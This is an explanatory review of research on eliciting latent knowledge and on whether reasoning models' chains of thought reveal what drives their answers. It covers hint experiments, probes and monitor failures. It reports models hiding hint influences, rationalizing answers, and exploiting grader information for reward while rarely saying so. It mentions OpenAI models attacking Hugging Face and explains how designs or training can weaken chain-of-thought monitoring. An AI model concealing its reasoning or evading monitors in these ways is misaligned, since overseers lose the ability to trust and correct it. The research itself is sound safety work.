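# Whether the Written Reasoning of AI Models Reveals What They Know

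## Background: the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and what written reasoning adds

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a vast amount of text, that produces new text one fragment at a time. The strongest current ones are reasoning models, which write out a long working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In it they try approaches, check figures and sometimes remark on what they are about to do. People have come to rely on reading this text. After several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, according to a remark by the policy analyst Peter Wildeford reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026).

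Latent knowledge is information that a model holds and can use, whether or not it ever states it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such information when people cannot check the report. Reasoning models would have gone a long way towards solving ELK by accident if their written reasoning were a dependable record of what they know. If the record is only partial, the problem remains for everything they compute without writing it down.

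### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, is the standard statement of ELK. It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a single diamond. The vault's machinery can act in combinations too complex for a person to follow, so an AI system runs it. The system's central component is a predictor that takes the camera picture and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. People judge sample videos as good or bad, the developers train a model to predict those judgments, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video the model rates as good.

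Some sequences of actions end with the diamond gone and the camera still showing a diamond, perhaps because a thief has put a screen in front of the lens. The search judges sequences by their video, so it rates such a sequence as highly as one that keeps the diamond safe, and may well pick it. Extra cameras help only until some sequence defeats those too.

Yet the predictor seems to have the missing information, since it could hardly predict what a doctored camera will show without having worked out that something happened to the camera. Christiano and colleagues count a model as giving a bad answer despite knowing better when it understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong about something concrete, and it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. These criteria don't depend on whether the model has intentions or is "lying".

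The proposal is to question the predictor through a second output, called a reporter. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Training it requires questions with known answers, which people can supply only for situations they understand. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is easy to spot, and label the resulting videos. The hope is that a reporter trained on easy cases will also answer honestly in hard ones.

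Two different reporters would pass this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose for simplicity that the predictor and the human each reason with a network of variables linked by probabilities. The direct translator converts the values the predictor has inferred into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those variables for the diamond and reports that it is in a robber's bag. The human simulator does not use the predictor's inferred values. It works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

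The training set contains only situations where people can tell what happened, so what the predictor has inferred matches what a human would conclude from the video. The direct translator and the human simulator therefore give identical answers on it and get the same loss, the error score that training reduces. Their answers differ only when the predictor's inference differs from the human's conclusion, and those are the situations where a reporter is needed. Mislabeled examples make the problem worse, because the direct translator gets a higher loss for answering correctly than the human simulator gets for reproducing the labelers' mistakes.

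Much of the 2021 report consists of proposed fixes, each with a counterexample. A human operator could tamper with the vault on purpose and label the result truthfully, which would expose a reporter that imitates a less informed observer. But a reporter could instead imitate a better-informed human, and it would still fail on tampering that no human understands. The developers could also penalize complex reporters, since translating a few concepts should be simpler than simulating a whole person. But as the predictor grows, the translation becomes more complex while the simulated person does not, so this advantage shrinks. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents a penalty on computing time as more promising but leaves open whether it would work.

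Nearly five years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the core of the argument into theorems. In their model, the evaluator rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent capable enough to score optimally in all circumstances simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally capable agents may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. This second theorem rules out a guarantee that such a method will work, but does not estimate how often training goes wrong. It also does not apply to methods that look inside the model or that favor honest agents among equally successful ones.

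The problem takes a slightly different form in language models, because they are first trained to predict text that people wrote. Christiano and colleagues wondered whether such models use words to explain their own beliefs or merely to predict what a human would say. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that people often write false things. The most likely continuation of a text may therefore be false, so asking a model what it thinks is a weak test. None of these discussions covers chain of thought. The difference it makes depends on how a language model computes.

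### What a transformer can compute between two words

Nearly all frontier language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list then passes up through a stack of layers. At each layer the model updates the list for one position in the text, using the lists that the layer below produced for the same position and for all earlier ones. With h(l, t) for the list after layer l at position t, the rule is

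h(l, t) = F(h(l−1, 1), h(l−1, 2), …, h(l−1, t)),

where F is whatever operation layer l performs. From the list at the top layer the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. The drawn token becomes the input at position t+1, at the bottom of the stack, and the process starts again. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and the numbers inside it are the activations.

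In the formula, each step moves information up one layer, either at the same position or to a later one. A chain of computation in which each step needs the result of the previous one therefore cannot continue past the top layer, no matter how many positions the text has. Information can get from the top layer back to the bottom only through a token that the model has written.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, bases its case for reading the chain of thought largely on this fact. The argument depends on the work being serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. Adding a thousand numbers takes many operations, but a machine can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. A thousand serial steps generally allow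 no such shortcut. Transformers can do an enormous amount of parallel work in one forward pass but have little room for serial work.

Chain of thought lets a model compute for many more serial steps, but each token carries far less information than the activations can hold. A model with 94 layers, counting each layer as one step, gets at most 94 serial steps before it has to write a token. Over 1,000 tokens of chain of thought, the limit rises to 94 × 1,000 = 94,000 steps, provided that each token passes on something the next stretch of computation needs. If the model has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂(150,000), or about 17 bits. A thousand tokens carry at most about 17,000 bits, roughly two kilobytes, and ordinary prose carries a good deal less because so much of it is predictable. By comparison, if the activations at each position are a list of 4,096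 numbers of 16 bits each, one layer at one position has room for over 65,000 bits.

The model can still use conclusions it has not written down. Layer 61 at position 500 can take in what layer 60 produced at position 10, so an unwritten conclusion from near the start of the reasoning stays available hundreds of tokens later and can influence every one of them without leaving a trace in the text. But the conclusion cannot go back to the earlier layers. Only 34 layers remain after layer 60, and any further work on the conclusion has to fit into those 34 or go through writing. The architecture therefore limits how many steps the model can chain together without writing, but it puts no comparable limit on how much information the model can hold unwritten, or for how long.

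A layer is also a loose unit, since one layer contains many operations. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure depth in elementary operations instead. They treat the whole computation as a circuit, mark the points that a person could read, such as written tokens, and take the longest path between such points. For Google's Gemma 3 models they calculate upper bounds of between 4,490 operations for the smallest model they treat and 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer with L layers, lists of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

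depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with both logarithms rounded up.

For 94 layers, 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 94 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 7,708. Doubling the length of the text adds only one operation per layer, so longer documents barely help a model think longer without writing. Adding layers helps more, but developers have added them slowly. Sheffield and colleagues find no open-weight reasoning model with a total above 17,000.

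How much thinking a model can do in a few thousand operations is an empirical question, and the amount is growing even where models are not getting deeper. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought.

The limit also applies only to a particular design. A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before writing a token, which multiplies the silent depth by the number of loops. Kahn reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had built part of its Astra model this way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this is compatible with a doubling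 or tripling over the models just before Astra, which would equal years of ordinary growth. Other designs feed the list of numbers back into the first layer in place of a token. Silent depth then grows with every step of reasoning, and the argument from serial depth no longer applies.

Even for an ordinary transformer, the argument's conclusion is only that some information must pass through the tokens. Whether people can understand that information is a separate question. Korbak and colleagues give pretraining as a reason to think they can, since a model that has learned from human text tends to use words roughly as humans do. But they caution that a model could come to use tokens with private meanings, and that even on a hard task the text might contain the harmless part of the reasoning while the damning part happens in the activations. They also distinguish the necessity of writing from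 the propensity to write. A model often reasons aloud on problems it could solve silently, which is useful to a monitor, but nothing in the architecture requires it to do so.

### A text that nobody grades

The other reason to expect something from the chain of thought lies in how developers produce reasoning models. They start from a model trained to predict text and apply outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model receives a problem x, writes a chain of thought z, and gives an answer y. A checker compares y with a known solution, or runs the program that the model wrote, and returns a reward R(x, y). In its simplest form the training step then moves the model's parameters in the direction

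R(x, y) × gradient of [log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z)].

The first logarithm covers the chain of thought, z, and the second covers the answer. Training makes both more likely when the answer is correct, even if the reasoning was unclear, impolite or irrelevant, because the reward does not depend on z. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought in this respect to activations, which training also shapes only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. They infer that the chain of thought may contain things that would lose reward if they appeared in the final output, such as an intention to cheat.

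Evaluators grade a reporter's answers, so their beliefs directly affect its loss, and imitating those beliefs is a perfect strategy. A chain of thought is not rewarded for agreeing with what a reader would believe, so it lacks the pressure that favors the human simulator.

But this training doesn't push the model to report what it knows, either. It rewards text that helps the model reach the answer, and writing down a fact already available in the activations does not help. A chain of thought is therefore closer to scratch paper than to testimony. Scratch paper can reveal more than testimony because it isn't written for an audience, but it can also leave out whatever the writer could do in their head.

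The graded answer and the ungraded text are also not fully separate, because the same parameters produce both. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model only to give safe-looking outputs can make its reasoning look safe too. Developers who grade the reasoning itself recreate the reporter's problem directly. Pretraining can cause a subtler problem, because the model learned to write reasoning by imitating people's explanations, which are written partly for the benefit of readers. The model can carry over that manner even if no one rewarded it.

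### Faithfulness, monitorability and four cases

People often confuse faithfulness with monitorability. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what caused the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader of that reasoning can predict a property of the model's behavior, such as whether its code cheats on a test. Definitions of monitorability vary a little. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the term to actions and other evidence as well as text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides the monitorability of the text into legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning that the output needed).

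*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) bases its analysis of monitorability on I(Z; O | X), the amount by which the chain of thought Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who has already seen the prompt X. If this quantity is zero, reading the reasoning cannot help predict the output any better than reading the prompt alone. A high value does not prove that the reasoning is faithful, because a chain of thought that merely announces the verdict in its first line predicts the output very well, whatever produced the verdict.

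The two properties can also diverge in the other direction. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had an open-weight model, DeepSeek-14B, look for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. They trained a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activations, to detect whether the model's reasoning had identified a vulnerability. Then they neutralized the direction in the activations that the probe relied on. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralized random directions instead. This is modest evidence that the computation behind the stated step had some influence on the answer.

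Li and colleagues also gave the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer to a jury of three OpenAI models and asked whether the analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human labels 42 percent of the time, while always replying "correct" would have scored 53 percent. In one case all three jurors accepted an explanation of a memory error that could not occur, because the functions involved all stop at the same character. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the problem was probably the monitor. The 59 cases are too few for a reliable measurement, but they illustrate why a monitor's failure does not prove that the written reasoning is unfaithful.

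A finer division is useful for latent knowledge. Suppose a company uses a reasoning model to check expense claims, and the model has detected from the typeface and numbering that one receipt is forged. Four things can happen.

1. Knowledge used and written: the chain of thought mentions the odd numbering, and the model rejects the claim because of it.
2. Knowledge used but unwritten: the forgery tips the model towards rejection, while the chain of thought discusses only a missing signature.
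3. Knowledge held but unused: the activations distinguish forged receipts from genuine ones, and a probe can find the difference, but the model would have reached the same verdict without it.
4. Reasoning written but not what drove the answer: the chain of thought goes through the receipt's arithmetic line by line and ends in rejection, though the model would have rejected the claim whatever the sums came to.

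One transcript can contain several of these at once. For example, the text about the missing signature may have no effect on the verdict and may obscure the forgery that the model does not mention. Telling these cases apart requires different experiments as well as reading the transcript. Researchers can change the receipt and see whether the verdict changes, which tests whether the model uses the information they altered. They can also edit the chain of thought midway and let the model continue, which tests whether the written reasoning affects the verdict. To find knowledge that the model has but does not use, they have to examine its activations. Even if a probe finds information there, that does not by itself show that the model relied on it.

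Written reasoning falls short of the direct translator sought in ELK. If asked whether the receipt is genuine, a direct translator would report the forgery even if the model had used that knowledge without writing it down, or had not used it at all. The chain of thought reveals the forgery only if the model wrote about it.

### Where the answers differ

The most optimistic argument that written reasoning makes a model's knowledge readable is that some tasks can't be done without it. When a task needs a long serial computation, the model has to put intermediate results in the text, and planning to sabotage a project or escape detection seems to be such a task. This argument works only if the tokens keep roughly their ordinary meanings and the most serious harms really require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think the second condition is likely to hold for many severe risks, but call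 it an open question.

A more pessimistic answer is that models can use much of their knowledge with little serial computation. Spotting a forged receipt may need no more than one forward pass, and so, for a strong enough model, may noticing that a camera has a screen in front of it. On this view, the ELK problem remains for anything a model can work out without writing, and the range of such things is growing. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who test frontier models before release for the AI Security Institute, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

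Other researchers would read the activations directly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) collects earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that probes trained without labels find directions in the activations that track truth. These findings suggest that knowledge is often present before the output expresses it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) offers the optimistic hypothesis that what a truthful persona would know might remain readable inside the model even while an untruthful persona is producing the words. But anything trained to turn activations into sentences is also a reporter, so someone has to check its reports too.

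Another answer is to try to predict bad behavior instead of finding out what the model knows. A monitor then needs text that predicts the behavior, and it matters less whether the text accurately describes the model's computation. That may be all a company needs in ordinary use. It would fail in the diamond example, because the behavior looked fine on camera and only the predictor had the information that something was wrong.

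## Hints that change an answer without being mentioned

Someone reading only a transcript can't tell whether the reasoning left out something that affected the answer, because they don't know what affected it. Researchers therefore add a hint to a question, check whether the answer changes, and then search the chain of thought for any sign of the hint.

### How the experiment works

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give a typical example. They ask a model a multiple-choice question about which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly picks Mississippian. They then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, Hohokam, and the model picks Hohokam. In one response it writes that Mississippian seems the best fit but that it should respect the professor's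 choice. In another it asserts that the Hohokam were the mound builders and never mentions the professor.

The score is a fraction:

score = (switches to the hinted option where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted option)

Suppose an experimenter asks a model 200 questions, first without a hint and then with one. The model switches to the hinted answer on 60 of them, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of those 60. The score is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. The other 140 questions don't count, because the model either kept its original answer, which may already have been the hinted one, or switched to another option. The score therefore doesn't measure how often hints sway a model. A model that switches to the hinted answer on only four questions and mentions the hint on one of them also gets 25%, although it followed a hint without mentioning it only three times in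 200 questions.

Some of the 60 switches would have happened anyway, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Chua and Evans found that 1% to 5% of answers changed for reasons unrelated to the cue, while their cues typically changed 10% to 30%. At the 5% rate, 10 of the 200 answers would change without any hint. If those 10 were spread evenly over the three other options, about three would land on the hinted one. The hint did not cause those three switches, so they should come out of the denominator, and the score becomes 15 ÷ 57, or 26%. The correction is small here but grows when the hint is weak. With 12 switches and 3 mentions, removing three chance switches raises the score from 25% to 33%.

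Other experimenters design their studies to avoid this problem. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) uses 200 to 500 samples for each question and condition to compare frequencies instead of single answers. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the particular wrong answer that the hint suggests. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares eleven models with a no-hint baseline. Every model gave the hinted answer more often with a simple hint than without one, and much of the hints' influence was concealed. The measured increase in unfaithfulness ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5, so chance doesn't explain the effect, and recent models still show it.

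### From biased examples to reasoning models

The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the answer options in a prompt's examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a suite of tasks. The written explanations gave reasons for the wrong answers but never mentioned the ordering.

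Those were not reasoning models. Chua and Evans found that reasoning models mentioned some hints more often. When the professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. When the hint was a black square printed next to one option, R1 described it 25 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the best non-reasoning model. But when a user replied "Are you sure?" and the model changed its answer, almost no response from any model gave the user's doubt as the reason.

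Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran the experiment with six kinds of hint:

- an expert's opinion
- a claim that the model gave this answer earlier
- a visual pattern
- an answer in the question's metadata
- information about what the grading program expects
- an answer from unauthorized access to the key

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the results. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Further reinforcement learning on outcomes raised these rates modestly before they leveled off. When the training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

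The plateau is roughly what we would expect from rewarding only the final answer, since a model can copy a letter from the prompt without writing about it. This explanation does not apply to tasks that a model cannot do without writing.

### Twelve open-weight models and two ways of counting

Young repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The models switched answers 10,276 times in response to the five text-based hints. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

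These scores are much higher than those Chen and colleagues reported. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study and 39 percent in theirs. The difference does not show progress, because Young's hints were more explicit (the one about unauthorized access included a direct instruction to use the information), the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and the judges applied different criteria.

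The choice of classifier matters a great deal. Young also scored the same 10,276 switches with a second classifier, which gave 82.6 percent. It first searches the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor suggested", then passes only the unmatched cases to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Switches | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
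| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grading system expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, traces the gap to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. In a typical disputed response, the model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and concludes that it "also" arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but the Sonnet judge doesn't, because the text presents the professor as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible. But in all these cases the model gave a different answer without the hint, so unless it switched by chance, its claim to have reached B independently is misleading. Readers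 can learn from such a transcript that the professor came up, but not why the model chose B. The choice of classifier can also change how models rank, as with Qwen3.5-27B, which comes first of the twelve under the phrase search and panel but seventh under the Sonnet judge.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user sees. A keyword count found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought and 28.6 percent of the answers. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 93 percent and zero. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress in their answers what they recognize in their reasoning. The format may be a simpler explanation, since the prompt asked for exactly one option and gave the model no reason to discuss anything else. Either way, the model had the information and left it out of its answer, so in these cases a reader can learn more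 by also reading the chain of thought.

A wrapper around the model can also produce a perfect score without changing how the model reasons. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a second model to check whether the explanation credits the hint. If it doesn't, the wrapper deletes the hint and asks again. The answer goes back to what it was without the hint and drops out of the denominator, so the only switches left are acknowledged ones. If the original model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the second model makes no errors, and some acknowledged switches remain, the score is exactly 1. This may be a useful safeguard because it removes the undisclosed influence, but it doesn't show what the original model knew.

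### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint

The hint experiments might reveal little about ordinary use, because people seldom add a professor's opinion to their questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for hidden influences in plainly worded questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of comparison questions in which the second question reverses the first. In one pair, the questions are whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the correct answers are No and Yes.

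Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts. In the example Arcuschin and colleagues show, it reasoned that a place in the Northern Hemisphere cannot be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. The same argument gives Yes to the second question, but the model answered No in 126 of 200 attempts, now reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each chain of thought looks passable alone, but comparing them suggests that the model already favored No and found an argument to support it.

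Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards Yes or No across the whole group of similar questions, and its errors went in the direction of that lean. By this count, 13.49 percent of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04 percent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

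These percentages are not comparable with the hint scores because they are percentages of all pairs, whereas the hint scores are percentages of only the cases where the influence changed the answer. A rate of 0.04 percent therefore means that this kind of bias almost never decided an answer. It doesn't mean that the model would disclose the bias when the bias did decide an answer.

Another possible explanation is that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. To check, Arcuschin and colleagues separated the pairs where the model cited different facts from those where it kept the facts and changed the argument. In the median model, 18 percent of unfaithful pairs involved a changed argument and no biased change of facts, so differences in recall cannot explain them. About half involved changed facts alone. The researchers suspect that the model chose facts to fit its answer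 in those pairs too, because it gives the right value for one question and a wrong one for its reverse, but the evidence there is weaker.

### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to how others have used the hint score. A transformer's computation is spread over many components, and any written description of it must leave things out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without misrepresenting how the model reached its answer.

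Researchers first tested small open-weight models, then two larger ones. In one test, they took chains of thought that did not mention the hint, replaced each with three dots, and asked the model for its answer again. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent for Llama-3.2-3B when the hint was a black square.

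A second test divides the hint's effect into two parts. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint, let c and c_h be the chains of thought written in response to each, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the original question is kept but the reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote when given the hint. If the probability starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.30 with only the hint added and to 0.25 with only the reasoning swapped, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.15. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on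 all three sets of questions. So the hint influenced the answers partly through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentioned it.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced the effect of unmentioned hints sentence by sentence. They collected 40 cases where a DeepSeek-R1 model of 14 billion parameters gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. For each case, they copied the first sentence of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The reasoning was slightly biased throughout, both in what the model recalled and in how often it reconsidered. Across the full set of transcripts, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt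 had a hint.

Both results are good evidence that the written reasoning influences the model's answer. They are weaker evidence that the reasoning is faithful, because an argument the model made up to support the hinted option can also help lead it to choose that option.

In their other main test, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that followed the hint would mention it. With the professor hint and k = 16, this chance was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B, which they interpret as a sign that omissions are mostly due to compression. But the measure rises with k for any model that ever mentions the hint. If each response has a 13 percent chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A monitor usually has just one transcript to read, and 87 percent of transcripts would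 still omit the hint. With the black-square and metadata hints, extra samples barely raised the chance for the small models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this contrast reflects a real difference between the hints, but a lower chance of mention per response would produce much the same pattern. At 1 percent per response, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is only 0.15.

Their automated judge was also poor at detecting mentions, with 36 percent precision and 31 percent recall. The findings held when they repeated the three-dots test, and another that makes the model unlearn individual steps, on transcripts with none of the hint's wording.

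Barez and colleagues set a different standard, under which an explanation must disclose every factor critical to the conclusion but need not describe every internal computation. By this standard, leaving out a hint that flipped the answer is a failure even if every written step contributed to the answer. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what "faithful" should mean. Completeness is the relevant standard for eliciting knowledge. Zaman and Srivastava show that one can't infer from a missing hint that the rest of the reasoning is a sham, but a reader of the transcript still doesn't learn about the hint.

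### Influence and knowledge of influence

A voter may favor the first name on a ballot without noticing the order of the names, so even an honest voter could not report the influence. A model may likewise be unable to report what influenced its answer. If the model represents the influence but leaves it out of the text, the influence is latent knowledge, and a good enough reporter could reveal it. If no part of the model records the influence, even a perfect direct translator could not report it.

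The basic experiment measures only whether the model switches its answer and whether it mentions the hint, and a silent switch is compatible with both explanations. When the hint is text, we can conclude a little more. The professor's opinion was in the prompt and the answer moved to the option it named, so, unless the switch was due to chance, the model must have held that information and used it, as with the forged receipt that tips a verdict without appearing in the reasoning. But the model could know what the professor thinks without knowing that this opinion changed its answer. To know that, it would need some record of how much weight the opinion received, or of what it would have answered without it. The experimenters know the answer without the hint because they ran the model twice, but the model never saw the other run when it answered with the hint.

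The experiments show even less about influences like the order of the options or a lean towards No. The model may tend to produce one answer more than another without anything in its activations representing that tendency. The gradual bias that Macar and colleagues found makes this easier to imagine, since many small nudges can add up to a different answer without the model registering the influence at any one point.

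Models can sometimes put a hint's influence into words, as when a response says the model should defer to the professor. But some evidence suggests that models represent more than they write. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on the activations of three small models, using only transcripts that did not mention the hint. For the Qwen and Gemma models, the probes identified the option the hint had named more than 86 percent of the time at the end of the reasoning, even when the model had not followed the hint.

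Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to tell whether an answer depended on the hint or merely agreed with it, and the probes did this better than GPT-5-nano did from reading the whole transcript. This comes closer to finding a record of the hint's influence. But a model that is unsure of an answer is presumably easier to sway, so a probe might succeed by detecting uncertainty about the question. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features play any causal role. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trains a similar probe, using labels based on the model's answer probabilities with and without the hint, and that probe might also be detecting uncertainty.

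Arcuschin and colleagues report a related case from competition mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one example for n = 2, found that it failed, and then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. When they showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it called the deduction invalid. The model could evidently recognize the flaw, but the second conversation can't show that it had done so when it wrote the step.

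An internal representation that tracks the hint's effect while the hint stays the same would be better evidence that a model knows what influenced its answer. Researchers could look for one by comparing questions that the model is equally uncertain about, where the professor's opinion changes only some of the answers. If no such representation exists, questioning the model doesn't help, and people have to find the influence as Turpin and colleagues did, by changing the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

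## Answers that can be read from activations before they are written

A model may have no record of what influenced its answer, but it eventually has to write the answer. Researchers can therefore compare when the answer becomes readable in the activations and in the text.

### Three readings of an unfinished chain of thought

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, made this comparison for two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which tend to take several steps to work out. The researchers cut off each chain of thought at many points and predicted the model's final answer from the unfinished part in three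 ways:

- An attention probe reads one layer's activations at every token so far and outputs a probability for each option.
- A forced answer comes from the model itself. The researchers insert the marker that ends the reasoning, add the opening of an answer, and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters.
- A text reader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees only the question, the options and the reasoning so far. Its instructions are to infer which option the model is heading for without solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text shows no clear leaning.

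The attention probe works by taking a weighted average over the text. In its simplest form, for activations h₁ to hₜ,

weight of token i = exp(q · hᵢ) ÷ sum over all tokens j of exp(q · hⱼ)

option scores = W × (weighted average of h₁ … hₜ)

Training adjusts q, which determines how much each token counts, and W, which turns the average into scores for A to D. Boppana and colleagues set the training label to the letter the model later gave, whether or not that letter was correct.

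On MMLU questions held back from training, the best probe for R1 predicted the final answer 87.98 percent of the time, averaged over all positions in the text. An ordinary linear probe, which uses only the current token's activations, was right 31.85 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Boppana and colleagues infer that the model does not keep a copy of its current answer at every token. The answer seems to be represented at a few positions that later tokens can attend to, so a probe must also be able to use activations from earlier positions. Someone who tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the activations contained no early answer.

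To check that the attention probe was not solving the questions itself, the researchers trained a second probe on random labels, which scored 28 percent. This control rules out very little, because even a very capable probe could learn nothing from random labels that would help it answer new questions.

### How fast the text catches up

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predict R1's choice well from near the start of the reasoning, while the text reader matches their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three predict it poorly at first and improve together. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative because the model keeps writing as though it were still deciding. Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, adds in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the word is not meant to imply deception.

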